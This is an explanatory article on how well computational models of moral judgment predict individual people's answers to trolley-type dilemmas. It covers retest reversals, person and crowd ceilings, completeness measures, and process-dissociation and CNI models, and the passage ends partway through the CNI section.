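# How well computational models of human moral judgment predict individual people's responses

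## What it means to predict one person's moral judgment

Computational models of moral judgment are formulas or programs that take a description of a moral situation and return the answer that people are likely to give. Psychologists build them to test theories of how people tell right from wrong, and computer scientists build them hoping that machines can predict what people will find acceptable. Researchers often test these models against a group's average answer, but predicting one person's answer is a different and usually harder problem.

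In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people on a railway track. A man on a footbridge above the track can push the large person beside him over the edge. If he does, the boxcar will kill that person but slow down before it reaches the five. People disagree about whether he should push. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website, and in the average country 51 percent chose the push. The same visitors agreed far more about the switch dilemma, in which the man can divert the boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In the average country, 81 percent chose to divert it.

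The task is to predict each person's answer to a moral question before they give it. A researcher has to choose the wording of the question first, because people may answer differently when asked whether an act is acceptable than when asked whether they would do it. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, people were more sensitive to moral norms when they judged an act, and leaned more toward doing nothing when they said what they would do. A model fitted to answers to one question may therefore mispredict answers to the other.

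### Three prediction tasks

Predicting the group's average means returning a share, such as 51 percent in favor of the push, without predicting any particular person's answer. Predicting a new person's answer means returning yes or no for someone whose earlier answers are unknown. The best guess is usually the majority's answer, unless the person's age, country or religion suggests a different one. When predicting a known person's answer to a new scenario, the model can use that person's earlier answers. If Ana has chosen to save the larger number of people in eight dilemmas, that is evidence about how she will answer the ninth.

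Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) ran this last kind of test in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website that shows each visitor 13 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. They fitted their model to each visitor's first eight choices and scored its predictions on the other five. For comparison, they fitted models with a single set of values for everybody, which make no adjustment for the individual visitor.

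Predicting a group's average moral judgment does not ensure predicting the judgments of its individual members. In *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) re-examined an experiment that two of them had helped run. On average, participants judged someone who helped a stranger to be morally better than someone who helped a cousin, but when the helper had to choose between the two, they judged helping the stranger to be worse. Both average differences were clear, yet only 62 of 203 participants in one experiment, and 59 of 203 in another, showed the whole pattern. Across ten publications, half of them on moral cognition, the share of participants who matched the published pattern ranged from 3 to 50 percent.

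The range doesn't show how common the problem is, because McManus and colleagues looked specifically for bad cases. The figures also count a participant as fitting a pattern only if they matched every comparison in it. The researchers point out that the group's pattern in their own experiment was still the most common one among individuals, at about 30 percent, compared with 13 percent for the next most common. That pattern is therefore the best guess for a new participant, though it would be wrong about 70 percent of the time.

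### What a theory has to specify

Three families of theory supply most of the ideas that go into these models. None of them predicts Ana's answer as it stands.

Dual-process theory traces moral judgments to a fast emotional or habitual process and a slower one that weighs outcomes. The slow process favors sacrificing one person to save five in both dilemmas, while the fast one produces a strong aversion to the push and little reaction to the switch. Cushman (2013) objected that both processes need feeling as well as information. He proposed instead that one process attaches value directly to actions, such as hitting, based on how they turned out in the past, and the other attaches value to expected outcomes, such as a broken nose. Part of his evidence is that people who fire a fake gun at someone show a bodily stress response, although they expect no harm. To predict a judgment from this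 account, a modeler has to specify which properties of an action trigger the aversion. Cushman lists two that experiments support: direct bodily force, and using the victim as a means to save the others. The modeler must also specify how strong the aversion is in Ana and in Ben, and how many lives outweigh it. The balance between the two processes may also change over time, since *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* proposes that people learn from experience which one to rely on.

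In contractualist models, people judge an act by what those affected could agree to, or by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. This differs from adding up benefits. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, gives the example of two people dividing ten tokens, each worth $1 to one of them and $2 to the other. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would never agree to it. A standard solution from bargaining theory maximizes the product of the two gains instead, and gives five tokens to each. A contractualist model needs a list of the parties, what each stands to gain or lose, and when they bargain. In the footbridge case, the timing can change the outcome. The large person already on the bridge has every reason to refuse to be pushed. If all six people had bargained before knowing who would stand where,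 each would have had a five-in-six chance of being on the track, and a policy of pushing would have looked attractive to all of them.

Rule-based models start from rules that people have learned, such as "no hitting" or "no stealing," and conditions under which a rule may be broken. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of shoving someone out of the way of a speeding train, which breaks the rule against hitting but which hardly anyone would condemn. The modeler has to write down the rules, decide which description of an act triggers them, and spell out the exceptions. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) uses the simplest version as a rival to its own contractualist model. This version has a single parameter, p, and predicts that people accept an act with probability p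 if no rule forbids it and with probability 1 − p if one does, so its prediction is the same for Ana and Ben.

All three theories therefore need features, weights and a choice rule to make predictions. Features are the properties of the scenario that count, such as lives saved or force used. Weights set how much each feature counts and may differ from person to person. The choice rule turns the resulting values into an answer.

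### The logistic choice rule

Most of the equations in this field end in the same formula. The logistic choice rule turns the difference in value between two options, A and B, into a probability of choosing A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v_A − v_B)))

When the two options have equal value, the probability is one half. As A pulls ahead, it climbs toward 1 without reaching it.

Suppose Ana and Ben both value each life saved at 0.5, and both dislike shoving a person to his death, which subtracts 1 for Ana and 3 for Ben. In the footbridge dilemma, pushing saves five lives, worth 2.5, so its total value is 1.5 for Ana and −0.5 for Ben. Doing nothing saves the large person, worth 0.5. The difference is +1 for Ana and −1 for Ben, and the formula gives a 73 percent chance that Ana favors the push and a 27 percent chance that Ben does. In the switch dilemma, which involves no shove, the difference is +2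 for both, and each has an 88 percent chance of favoring action. Two people who differ in only one weight can therefore agree about the switch and disagree about the footbridge.

Researchers estimate such weights from people's choices. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe experiments in which participants could earn extra money by letting another person receive extra electric shocks. The value of the harmful option is (1 − κ) times the extra money minus κ times the extra shocks, where κ is the participant's aversion to harming others. The logistic rule multiplies this value by another number, the slope. Participants almost always choose the higher-valued option when the slope is steep, but their choices look close to random when it is shallow.

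Eight answers provide little information for estimating many weights, and the model used by Kim and colleagues has 18. They dealt with this by assuming that each person's weights vary around the average weights of a group. When Ana's answers provide little information about how she values, for instance, the old against the young, the estimate for her stays near the group's average. It moves away as she gives more answers. The model can also use links between weights. For example, someone who places a high value on infants probably places a high value on pregnant women too.

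Even exact knowledge of Ana's weights would not make her answer certain. The model gives a 73 percent probability that she favors the push, so it should predict that she does, and that prediction should be wrong about one time in four. How much of that uncertainty comes from real inconsistency in people has to be measured.

### Testing on held-out answers

A model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce almost any set of answers after the fact. It fits chance patterns in the sample as well as real ones, which is called overfitting. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) give an example with 50 participants and 20 predictors that are unrelated to one another and each weakly correlated (0.1) with the outcome. A regression fitted to such data will on average seem to explain 45 percent of the variation in the outcome, but the same equation explains only 2 percent in new participants.

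A model's predictions should be tested on answers that were not used to fit it. A statistically significant effect may not improve those predictions. Rocca and Yarkoni (2021), in *Putting Psychology to the Test*, reanalyzed a large project that had repeated 13 classic psychology experiments. One experiment asked people how likely they would be to go to a football game on a freezing day if they had paid for the ticket, or if they had got it free. The effect of paying was highly significant and counted as a successful replication. Yet predicting new participants' answers from the version they had read was slightly less accurate than guessing the overall average for everyone. In another experiment from the same project, a misleadingly high or low number shifted people's estimates of the height of Mount Everest. That effect explained 57 percent of the variation in estimates, both among the participants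 used to fit the model and among new ones.

The answers researchers leave out of the training data determine what a test measures. They can test predictions about new people by leaving out all of those people's answers. Kim and colleagues instead left out some of each person's answers, which tests predictions about people the model already has data on. If other participants' answers to a scenario remain in the training data, a model can do well by learning what the majority said about it. Leaving out everyone's answers to that scenario prevents this.

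### Scores and baselines

Individual-level accuracy is the share of a particular person's held-out answers that a model predicts correctly. Studies usually report the average over many people. This figure is hard to interpret without the majority baseline, which is the accuracy reached by always predicting the group's most common answer to a question. If 81 percent of people favor acting in the switch dilemma, a model with 75 percent accuracy on that dilemma is 6 points below the baseline. The same accuracy on the footbridge dilemma, with a 51 percent majority, would be 24 points above it.

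Many studies also report AUC, or "area under the curve," which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" than to a randomly chosen "no," with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means the model separates the two answers perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. Predicting "act" for everybody in the switch dilemma is 81 percent accurate but has an AUC of only 0.5, so it helps to see both scores. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), a study of Moral Machine choices, reports both.

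Aggregate fit is how closely a model's outputs match a group's average answer to each scenario. Researchers often express it as a correlation across scenarios, which is high when the model gives higher numbers to the scenarios that more people approve of. Aggregate fit matters because, as *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) argues, an accurate model should capture how strongly people lean toward an answer as well as which answer most people choose. A correlation across people, by contrast, is high when, within a scenario, the model gives higher numbers to the people who say yes than to those who say no. A model whose only input is the scenario gives everyone the same number, so its outputs can't be correlated with differences in people's answers.

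Outside moral psychology, too, correlations between people can differ from correlations over time within one person. Fisher and colleagues (2018) compared the two in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* and found up to four times as much variance among individuals as the group data implied. In one of their examples, retold in *Person, Population, Mechanism*, more fearful people avoided more, but some individuals showed no such link over time, and a few were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

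A model can match average judgments perfectly and still often be wrong about individuals. Suppose 100 people answer three scenarios, and 55, 60 and 65 of them say yes. A model that outputs exactly 55, 60 and 65 percent has a correlation of 1 with the averages. If we score it on individuals by taking the more likely answer to each scenario, it predicts yes for every person every time, because all three outputs are above one half. Those predictions are right for 55, 60 and 65 of the 100 people, or 60 percent overall.

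The majority baseline is also 60 percent, so the perfect fit is no more accurate than the baseline. The AUC over all 300 answers is about 0.55, barely better than guessing, because the model can rank the scenarios but can't distinguish between people. Drawing each answer at random in the right proportions, to reproduce the spread of opinion, would lower accuracy to about 52 percent. A perfect correlation does not even guarantee that the model predicts the right majority. Outputs of 10, 15 and 20 percent also correlate perfectly with the averages, but they imply a "no" from everyone, which is right only 40 percent of the time.

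A model with no information about who is answering can predict at most 60 percent of these responses correctly. Whether information about the person would improve on that depends on how each individual answers, which the averages don't show. Perhaps 55 of 100 people say yes to all three scenarios, 5 to only the last two, 5 to only the last, and 35 to none. A model given each person's group would then be right every time. Or perhaps all 100 people are alike and each answers at random, with a 55, 60 or 65 percent probability of yes depending on the scenario. Information about the person would then not help. Both populations produce the same three averages, so distinguishing them requires repeated answers from the same people.

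## How consistent people are with themselves, and the limit this sets

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, about 95 percent of them British, to judge six sacrificial dilemmas, which are stories like the footbridge case in which one person's death would save five others. Participants rated whether the person in each story should act, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not," with "neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later they rated the same stories again, with the characters' names changed to make participants less likely to recognize them.

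Almost half of the ratings (49 percent) changed. Many of these changes don't affect a yes-or-no prediction, since someone who moves from 1 to 2 still thinks that the person should act. But in 14 percent of cases, the second rating fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from the first. The share of these reversals ranged from 8 percent in the most stable dilemma to 20 percent in the least stable. The average reversal covered 3.6 points of the scale, which is more than a small shift around the midpoint. More than half of participants reversed at least once: 33 percent on one dilemma and 21 percent on two or more.

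The retest correlation, between people's first and second ratings, averaged 0.66. The Transplant dilemma had the fewest reversals but a below-average correlation of 0.61. This may be because nearly everyone gave it a similar rating, since a correlation can be low when people differ little from one another.

### Whether people had changed their minds

A reversal could mean that someone thought the dilemma over and came to a different view. To check this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants back for a third round after another six to eight days, and 241 of them gave usable answers. They reasoned that a change of mind based on reasons should usually last, but participants who had reversed between the first two rounds were more likely than others to reverse in the third, with odds about five times as high. Only 16 percent of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas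 or discussing them had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for 19 percent of the reversals between the first two rounds. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflective thinking barely predicted who would reverse.

This is good evidence that most reversals were not reasoned changes of mind, though some may have been. Purely random answering would produce even more repeat reversals. Suppose Ana says "should" with the same probability each time. If her first two answers differ, her third is equally likely to match either, so she has a 50 percent chance of reversing again. Given an overall reversal rate of 14 percent, people whose first two answers agree would have only about an 8 percent chance of reversing on the third. The odds of a reversal would then be about 11 times as high after an earlier reversal, whereas the researchers found them to be five times as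 high. The comparison is rough because their statistical model also allowed for some participants being more changeable than others. People became slightly more consistent with practice, with a reversal rate of 12 percent and a correlation of 0.74 between the second and third rounds.

### Other retests of moral judgment

Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017) found the same correlation of 0.66 in an earlier study, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*. They asked 122 adults for yes-or-no answers to five sacrificial dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart, then correlated each person's average answers from the two sessions. The match with Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's figure is partly a coincidence, because they calculated a correlation for each of six dilemmas and then averaged the correlations. An average of five answers should be steadier than a single answer, since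 random slips partly cancel out. A correlation of 0.66 between averages therefore suggests that the single answers were less stable than that.

People are about as consistent on questionnaires about morality, though the results vary widely. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected retest correlations ranging from 0.44 for an interview that measures a person's level of moral reasoning to 0.72 for a short written test of the same thing. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. One team found correlations between 0.68 and 0.82 for its five scores, and another found 0.46 to 0.75. A longer gap between tests doesn't always lower the correlation. *Moralized Rationality* tests a questionnaire on whether people see relying on logic and evidence as a moral matter, and reports correlations of 0.75 after two months and 0.79 after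 four.

Psychologists usually treat a retest correlation of 0.70 as adequate, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that this threshold is only a convention. They wanted to know how often a person's judgment on one day contradicts their judgment on another, and they note that this is hard to tell from a retest correlation. Reversal rates measure it directly, and are also the better starting point for working out how accurate a prediction can be.

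### The person ceiling

Suppose that Ana chooses answer A to a particular dilemma with probability p, however she answered before. Two of her answers differ if she chooses A and then B, or B and then A. Each of these has probability p(1 − p), so her reversal rate, r, is

r = 2p(1 − p)

The best way to predict her is to name her favorite answer every time. That prediction is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Solving the first equation for p gives the accuracy in terms of the reversal rate:

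max(p, 1 − p) = (1 + √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The person ceiling is the best accuracy possible for a model that knows each person's tendencies perfectly. If Ana chooses A 90 percent of the time, she will give different answers 18 percent of the time when asked the same question twice, and the formula gives a ceiling of 90 percent.

A study's reversal rate is an average over many people, so the same rate can imply different ceilings on a model's accuracy. If everyone is equally changeable, a reversal rate of 14 percent gives a ceiling of 92 percent. The rate would also be 14 percent if 72 percent of people never changed their answers and the other 28 percent chose between the two answers at random, because half of the random group would reverse. A perfect model would then always be right about the steady group and right half the time about the random group, for a ceiling of 86 percent.

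All other mixtures fall between these two. Each person's ceiling is at least 1 minus their own reversal rate, so the group's average is at least 1 − r. The formula's curve is concave, so a varied group always has a lower average ceiling than a uniform group with the same reversal rate. The person ceiling for Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas is therefore between 86 and 92 percent. The same calculation gives a range for each dilemma, using the reversals between the first two rounds.

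| Dilemma | Retest correlation | Reversals | Implied person ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | 0.61 | 8% | 92–96% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 10% | 90–95% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 12% | 88–94% |
| Shark | 0.62 | 16% | 84–91% |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 16% | 84–91% |
| Gas | 0.55 | 20% | 80–89% |
| All six | 0.66 | 14% | 86–92% |

These ranges assume, among other things, that people answer afresh each time. If participants remembered their first rating and repeated it to be consistent, their answers were more random than the reversals suggest, and the true ceiling is lower. Real changes of mind make the true ceiling higher, because a model with up-to-date information might have fully predicted both answers from someone who was firmly in favor one week and firmly against the next.

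The calculation also treats anything that varies from week to week, such as mood or tiredness, as unpredictable. A model that learns from answers given in the same sitting, as Kim and colleagues' model did with the Moral Machine, might pick up some of these influences. It could then exceed a ceiling calculated from answers given a week apart.

The 14 percent figure counts cases where participants moved onto or off the midpoint as non-reversals. These make up about 11 percent of cases and have no clear yes or no on one of the two occasions. Leaving them out raises the reversal rate to about 16 percent and lowers the ceiling's range to 84–91 percent.

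It's unclear how far these numbers apply to other moral questions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested only sacrificial dilemmas, which set two moral concerns against each other and may be unusually hard. But the questionnaire results give some reason to think that answers to these dilemmas aren't unusually unstable. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) gives similar evidence. When people repeated kidney-allocation choices, they departed from their usual answer in roughly 10 to 18 percent of controversial cases.

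### Why retest agreement is not the ceiling

Retest agreement is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by retest agreement to show how close it comes to perfect, on the assumption that no model can predict people's answers better than people repeat them. They still do this in work on digital twins, which are language models that answer as a particular person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) quotes scores of 86 and 87.7 percent on this scale.

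Dividing a model's accuracy by retest agreement is misleading because the accuracy can be higher than the agreement. If Ana chooses A 90 percent of the time, her two answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent. The best possible model always predicts A and is right 90 percent of the time, so its ratio is 0.90/0.82, or 1.10. A model that is right only 82 percent of the time gets a ratio of exactly 1, which suggests that it can't improve, although it is 8 points below the ceiling. Retest agreement is lower than the ceiling because it compares two answers that can both vary, while the model's prediction stays the same and only Ana's answer varies. The error is largest for people who choose their favorite answer about 71 percent of the time, for whom the best possible model would get a ratio of 1.21.

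Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed the same thing by simulation. They created two artificial annotators who labeled examples yes or no, with probabilities set by the same logistic rule. This is equivalent to one person labeling the test examples twice. They trained a simple model on 1,000 of these noisy labels and tested it on 100 new examples. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted yeses that are correct and the share of actual yeses that the model finds. The model scored 0.67 against the annotators, who scored 0.58 against each other. In further simulations, the model sometimes scored below the annotators' agreement with each other when it lacked information they used. A model that scores below retest agreement may therefore be missing something about the person,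 but reaching that level doesn't show that it has captured everything.

Retest correlations need a similar correction. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how people judge whether images are authentic, restates the classical result that scores correlate with their true values at the square root of the scores' reliability. At a retest correlation of 0.66, a perfect model of people's lasting tendencies would correlate at about 0.81 with their ratings.

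The ratio also doesn't account for how easy the answers are to predict. If retest agreement on the switch dilemma were 86 percent, a model that predicted the majority answer for everyone would be right 81 percent of the time, and its ratio would be 94 percent, even though it used no information about individuals.

### The crowd ceiling

On questions that divide people, the limit is much lower for a model that isn't told who is answering. Suppose 60 percent of people favor A, 40 percent favor B, and everyone chooses their favorite 95 percent of the time. On any given day, the share who choose A is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 59 percent. A model given only the question can't do better than predicting A for everyone, which is right 59 percent of the time. This maximum is called the crowd ceiling. The person ceiling in the same population is 95 percent.

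For a question that many people have already answered, the majority baseline and the crowd ceiling are practically the same, because the researcher can look up which answer is more common. They differ for new questions, where a model has to predict the majority's answer from the scenario and its accuracy can fall anywhere below the crowd ceiling.

The 36 points between the two ceilings come entirely from stable differences between people. The footbridge dilemma may have a gap of about that size. In Awad and colleagues' data, 51 percent were in favor of the push, so a model without information about the person could be right only about 51 percent of the time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest implies a person ceiling of 90 to 95 percent for their version. The resulting gap of about 40 points is only a rough estimate, because the two studies used different samples and wordings. When nearly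 everyone agrees on a question, the two ceilings are close together and information about the person adds little.

### Completeness

With a baseline and a ceiling, a researcher can calculate how much of the distance between them a model covers. This share is the model's completeness:

completeness = (accuracy − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

In the imagined population, a model with 80 percent accuracy covers 21 of the 36 points between the majority baseline and the person ceiling, so it is 58 percent complete. Dividing its accuracy by retest agreement, which is 90.5 percent in that population, would make the model look better, at 88 percent.

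The measure comes from economics. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan introduced the idea in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), and Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues applied it to three kinds of experiment in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019). They start by observing that 55 percent accuracy would be a striking success in predicting whether a stock will rise or fall but a dismal result in predicting the movement of the Earth. Their formula uses prediction errors, but for yes-or-no answers it is equivalent to the version above.

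They estimated the ceiling with a lookup table. In one of their data sets, 179 students each stated, for 50 lotteries, the sure payment they considered as good as a ticket. The table predicts the average answer for each lottery in the training data. It makes no assumptions about how prizes and probabilities combine, so with enough answers per lottery, no model that knows only the lottery can do much better. The average squared error was 65.6 for the table and 103.8 for a baseline that predicted each lottery's expected payout. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard model of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, had an error of 67.4. This is far from zero, but it achieves 95 percent of the possible improvement over the baseline.

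The table gives every student the same prediction, so it estimates a crowd ceiling. Fudenberg and colleagues also sorted students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries and made a separate table for each group. In this test, which used a somewhat different sample of answers, the error fell to 55.5. A theory that had seemed nearly complete could therefore still improve by using a little information about who was answering. A completeness figure means little unless the researcher says which ceiling it uses. In the imagined population, with a coin-toss baseline of 50 percent, predicting A for everyone is 100 percent complete against the crowd ceiling and 20 percent complete against the person ceiling.

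A model can also have high completeness because it is flexible enough to fit even patterns of behavior that nobody has ever shown. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020), Fudenberg, Gao and Liang therefore proposed that researchers also report restrictiveness, which measures how badly a model fits made-up behavior. Einsiedler's *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead takes a theory's parameter values from earlier research, without fitting them to the new data. On lotteries with gains, cumulative prospect theory reached 66 percent of the completeness it had when fitted to the data, while a rival theory, disappointment aversion, reached only 3 percent.

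Estimating the person ceiling for moral judgments is harder than filling in a lookup table, because the same person has to answer the same question more than once. With two answers per person to each question, researchers can estimate only a range for the ceiling, and so only a range for completeness. If the majority baseline is 60 percent, a model with 75 percent accuracy is 58 percent complete with a ceiling of 86 percent, but 47 percent complete with a ceiling of 92 percent. Many data sets don't provide enough information to estimate even a range. According to *Consistency is Key* (2023), language-processing researchers very rarely report how often the same annotator gives the same label twice.

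## Predicting answers to trolley-type dilemmas

For the footbridge dilemma, the person ceiling is roughly 40 points above the crowd ceiling. A model that predicts someone's answer from their other answers, or from their personality, could therefore score well above the crowd ceiling.

Awad and colleagues gave every visitor three dilemmas, Switch, Loop and Footbridge, in random order. In Loop, as in Switch, the man can divert the boxcar onto a side track with one person on it, but this track curves back toward the five people, who survive only because that person's body stops the boxcar. In the average country, 81 percent chose to sacrifice one person to save five in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. This order was the same in all 42 countries.

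These averages limit how many people could have given each combination of answers, but they don't determine the exact numbers. If 100 people answered in the same proportions, between 30 and 49 of them would divert the boxcar in Switch but refuse to push in Footbridge, and at most 19 would push but refuse to divert. If everyone who accepts a sacrifice in one dilemma also accepts it in the dilemmas where more people do, the 100 people form four groups.

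| Switch | Loop | Footbridge | People out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 51 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 21 |
| Yes | No | No | 9 |
| No | No | No | 19 |

In this orderly population, a person's answers to Switch and Loop would help a lot in predicting whether they would push. A prediction that the 72 people who said yes to both would push, and that the other 28 would not, would be right 79 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 51 percent. But the same averages could come from people whose three answers are unrelated, in which case knowing two answers would not help predict the third.

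Differences between countries are easier to predict. Across 23 countries, the share of people who chose the push correlated at 0.64 with relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships. This is a correlation between national averages, so it doesn't show how well a person's country would predict that person's answer. The participants also weren't typical of their countries. Among those who filled in an optional survey, 75 percent were men and 75 percent were younger than 32.

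### What dual-process theory predicts

Greene and colleagues (2001) proposed the dual-process explanation of these cases in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*. If only the push triggers a strong emotional aversion, more people should accept the switch than the push, and those who accept the push should take longer to answer because they have to overcome it. Distracting people should make them less willing to push, since it interferes with the slower process that weighs outcomes. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that helps bring emotion into decisions, should make people more willing to push. Cushman's review describes experiments that support the predictions about distraction and brain damage.

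The evidence on response times is weaker. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) revised 46 dilemmas from earlier research to remove accidental differences in wording, and gave them to 43 Spanish-speaking students. Refusals to harm took 5.68 seconds on average and acceptances 5.66 seconds. Students answered fastest when a dilemma's average rating was near either end of the scale and slowest when it was near the middle, so speed seemed to depend on how clear-cut the dilemma was, whichever way they answered.

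Cohen and Quinlan (2025), in *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems*, object that dual-process theory predicts only the direction of an effect. The prediction that more people will accept the switch than the push is correct whether the shares are 81 and 51 percent or 81 and 80 percent. The theory also doesn't specify how the two processes compete, for instance whether they race each other or run in sequence. Cohen and Quinlan add that researchers often observe a shift in people's answers and conclude that the emotional process must have caused it, which assumes the theory instead of testing it.

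The objection is even stronger for individuals, because the theory counts against only one combination of answers, pushing the man but refusing to flip the switch. Ana could still accept both actions, refuse both, or accept only flipping the switch, and the theory alone gives no reason to expect one of these over the others.

In *Two Models of Moral Judgment*, Bretz and Sun (2018) compared a computer model of the conflict between emotion and reason with their own model, in which judgments arise from a person's basic motives. In simulations, the motivational model accounted for the findings that had supported the conflict theory and for a wider range of other results. These results are for groups, so the comparison doesn't show which model would better predict an individual's responses.

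### Action values and outcome values

Cushman's version of the theory is easier to turn into equations because it borrows two learning algorithms from computer science. A model-free learner stores a value for each action based on the rewards and punishments that followed it, but not why they followed. A model-based learner has a model of what each action leads to, and picks the action with the best expected outcome. If the usual road home is closed, the model-based learner can plan a new route at once, while the model-free learner has to find one by trial and error.

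In the simplest model-free algorithm, each experience moves the stored value part of the way toward the latest result:

new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

Suppose a child starts with a value of 0 for hitting, each punishment counts as −1, and the learning rate, α, is 0.5. After one punishment the value is −0.5, and after two it is −0.75. The negative value is now attached to hitting itself, so it applies even when hitting would do some good. This would explain why people dislike firing a fake gun at someone. It would also explain why they judge causing harm more harshly than allowing it, since doing nothing involves no action that could have a negative value.

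Predicting Ana's answer requires knowing how much her judgments depend on model-free and model-based values. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) measured something close to this in 36 people. Participants chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its own second pair of pictures about 70 percent of the time, and otherwise to the other picture's pair. Their choice from the second pair determined whether someone received a painful electric shock. When a shock follows one of the rarer transitions, a model-free learner tends to avoid the picture they chose first, because a shock came after it, while a model-based learner tends to choose it again, because it usually leads to the other pair.

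In a study by Lockwood and colleagues, participants relied more on model-free learning when the shocks went to a stranger than when they went to themselves. In an exploratory analysis, those who relied on it more in the stranger condition also tended to reject instrumental harm (harming an innocent person to help several others) more strongly. The correlation was 0.37 (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.62). If both measures follow a bell curve, one could use this correlation to predict whether someone is above or below the median in rejecting harm and be correct about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The interval corresponds to accuracies from 52 to 71 percent. The researchers measured rejection with a questionnaire, so these figures don't apply directly to answers about particular dilemmas.

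Another of their results fits Cushman's account less well. Participants judged 23 harmful acts that differed in how much suffering they caused and how unpleasant they would be to perform. Cushman's account links model-free learning to the unpleasantness of the act, but Lockwood and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two. Instead, several signs of model-free learning were stronger in people whose judgments followed the amount of suffering. They note that model-free learning responds to recent outcomes, which might explain this.

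### Process dissociation

A person who refuses to push in the footbridge dilemma may have a strong aversion to harm or may care little about the number of lives saved, and their answer to that dilemma alone doesn't show which. In *Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations in Moral Decision Making*, Conway and Gawronski (2013) tried to distinguish the two using a method called process dissociation. In philosophy, utilitarian ethics judges acts by their outcomes, and deontological ethics holds that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better outcomes.

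The method uses pairs of dilemmas. In an incongruent dilemma, such as pushing a man to save five people, the harmful act has the better outcome, so concern for outcomes and aversion to harm pull in opposite directions. In a congruent dilemma, such as pushing him to save an empty shed, both favor refusing. The model assumes that outcomes decide the answer with probability U. If they don't, aversion to harm decides it with probability D. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. This gives

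P(reject harm, congruent) = U + (1 − U)D

P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − U)D

and solving for the two parameters gives

U = P(reject harm, congruent) − P(reject harm, incongruent)

D = P(reject harm, incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose Ana rejects harm in 90 percent of congruent dilemmas and 40 percent of incongruent ones. Her U is 0.9 − 0.4, or 0.5, and her D is 0.4/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8. Ben rejects harm in 60 percent of congruent dilemmas and 40 percent of incongruent ones, so his U is 0.2 and his D is 0.5. They reject harm equally often in incongruent dilemmas like Footbridge, but by this measure Ana cares more than Ben about both outcomes and harm.

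Conway and Gawronski found that distraction lowered U and left D unchanged, while encouraging empathy for the victim raised D. These results support the idea that the parameters measure different things. But the researchers calculated U and D from participants' answers, then compared them across conditions or correlated them with personality. They did not test whether parameters calculated from some of a person's answers predicted the rest.

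The parameters probably wouldn't do well on such a test. The model turns two percentages into two parameters, and putting the parameters back into the equations gives the same two percentages. For a new incongruent dilemma, it gives both Ana and Ben a 40 percent chance of rejecting harm, which is how often they rejected it before. Switch and Footbridge are both incongruent, so the model also predicts that a person will answer them the same way, although at least 30 percent of people appear to answer them differently.

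### The CNI model

Refusing to push means doing nothing, so someone who generally prefers not to intervene will look like someone with a firm rule against killing. Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017) separated the two in *Consequences, Norms, and Generalized Inaction in Moral Dilemmas* by adding dilemmas in which a moral norm requires action, such as rescuing someone. In their CNI model, consequences decide the answer with probability C. If they don't, the norm decides it with probability N. If neither does, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

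The table shows the probability of doing nothing in each type of dilemma, with an example in which C is 0.3, N is 0.5 and I is 0.6.

| Norm | Effect of acting | Probability of doing nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids action | More harm than good | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 86% |
| Forbids action | More good than harm | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 56% |
| Requires action | More harm than good | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 51% |
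| Requires action | More good than harm | (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 21% |

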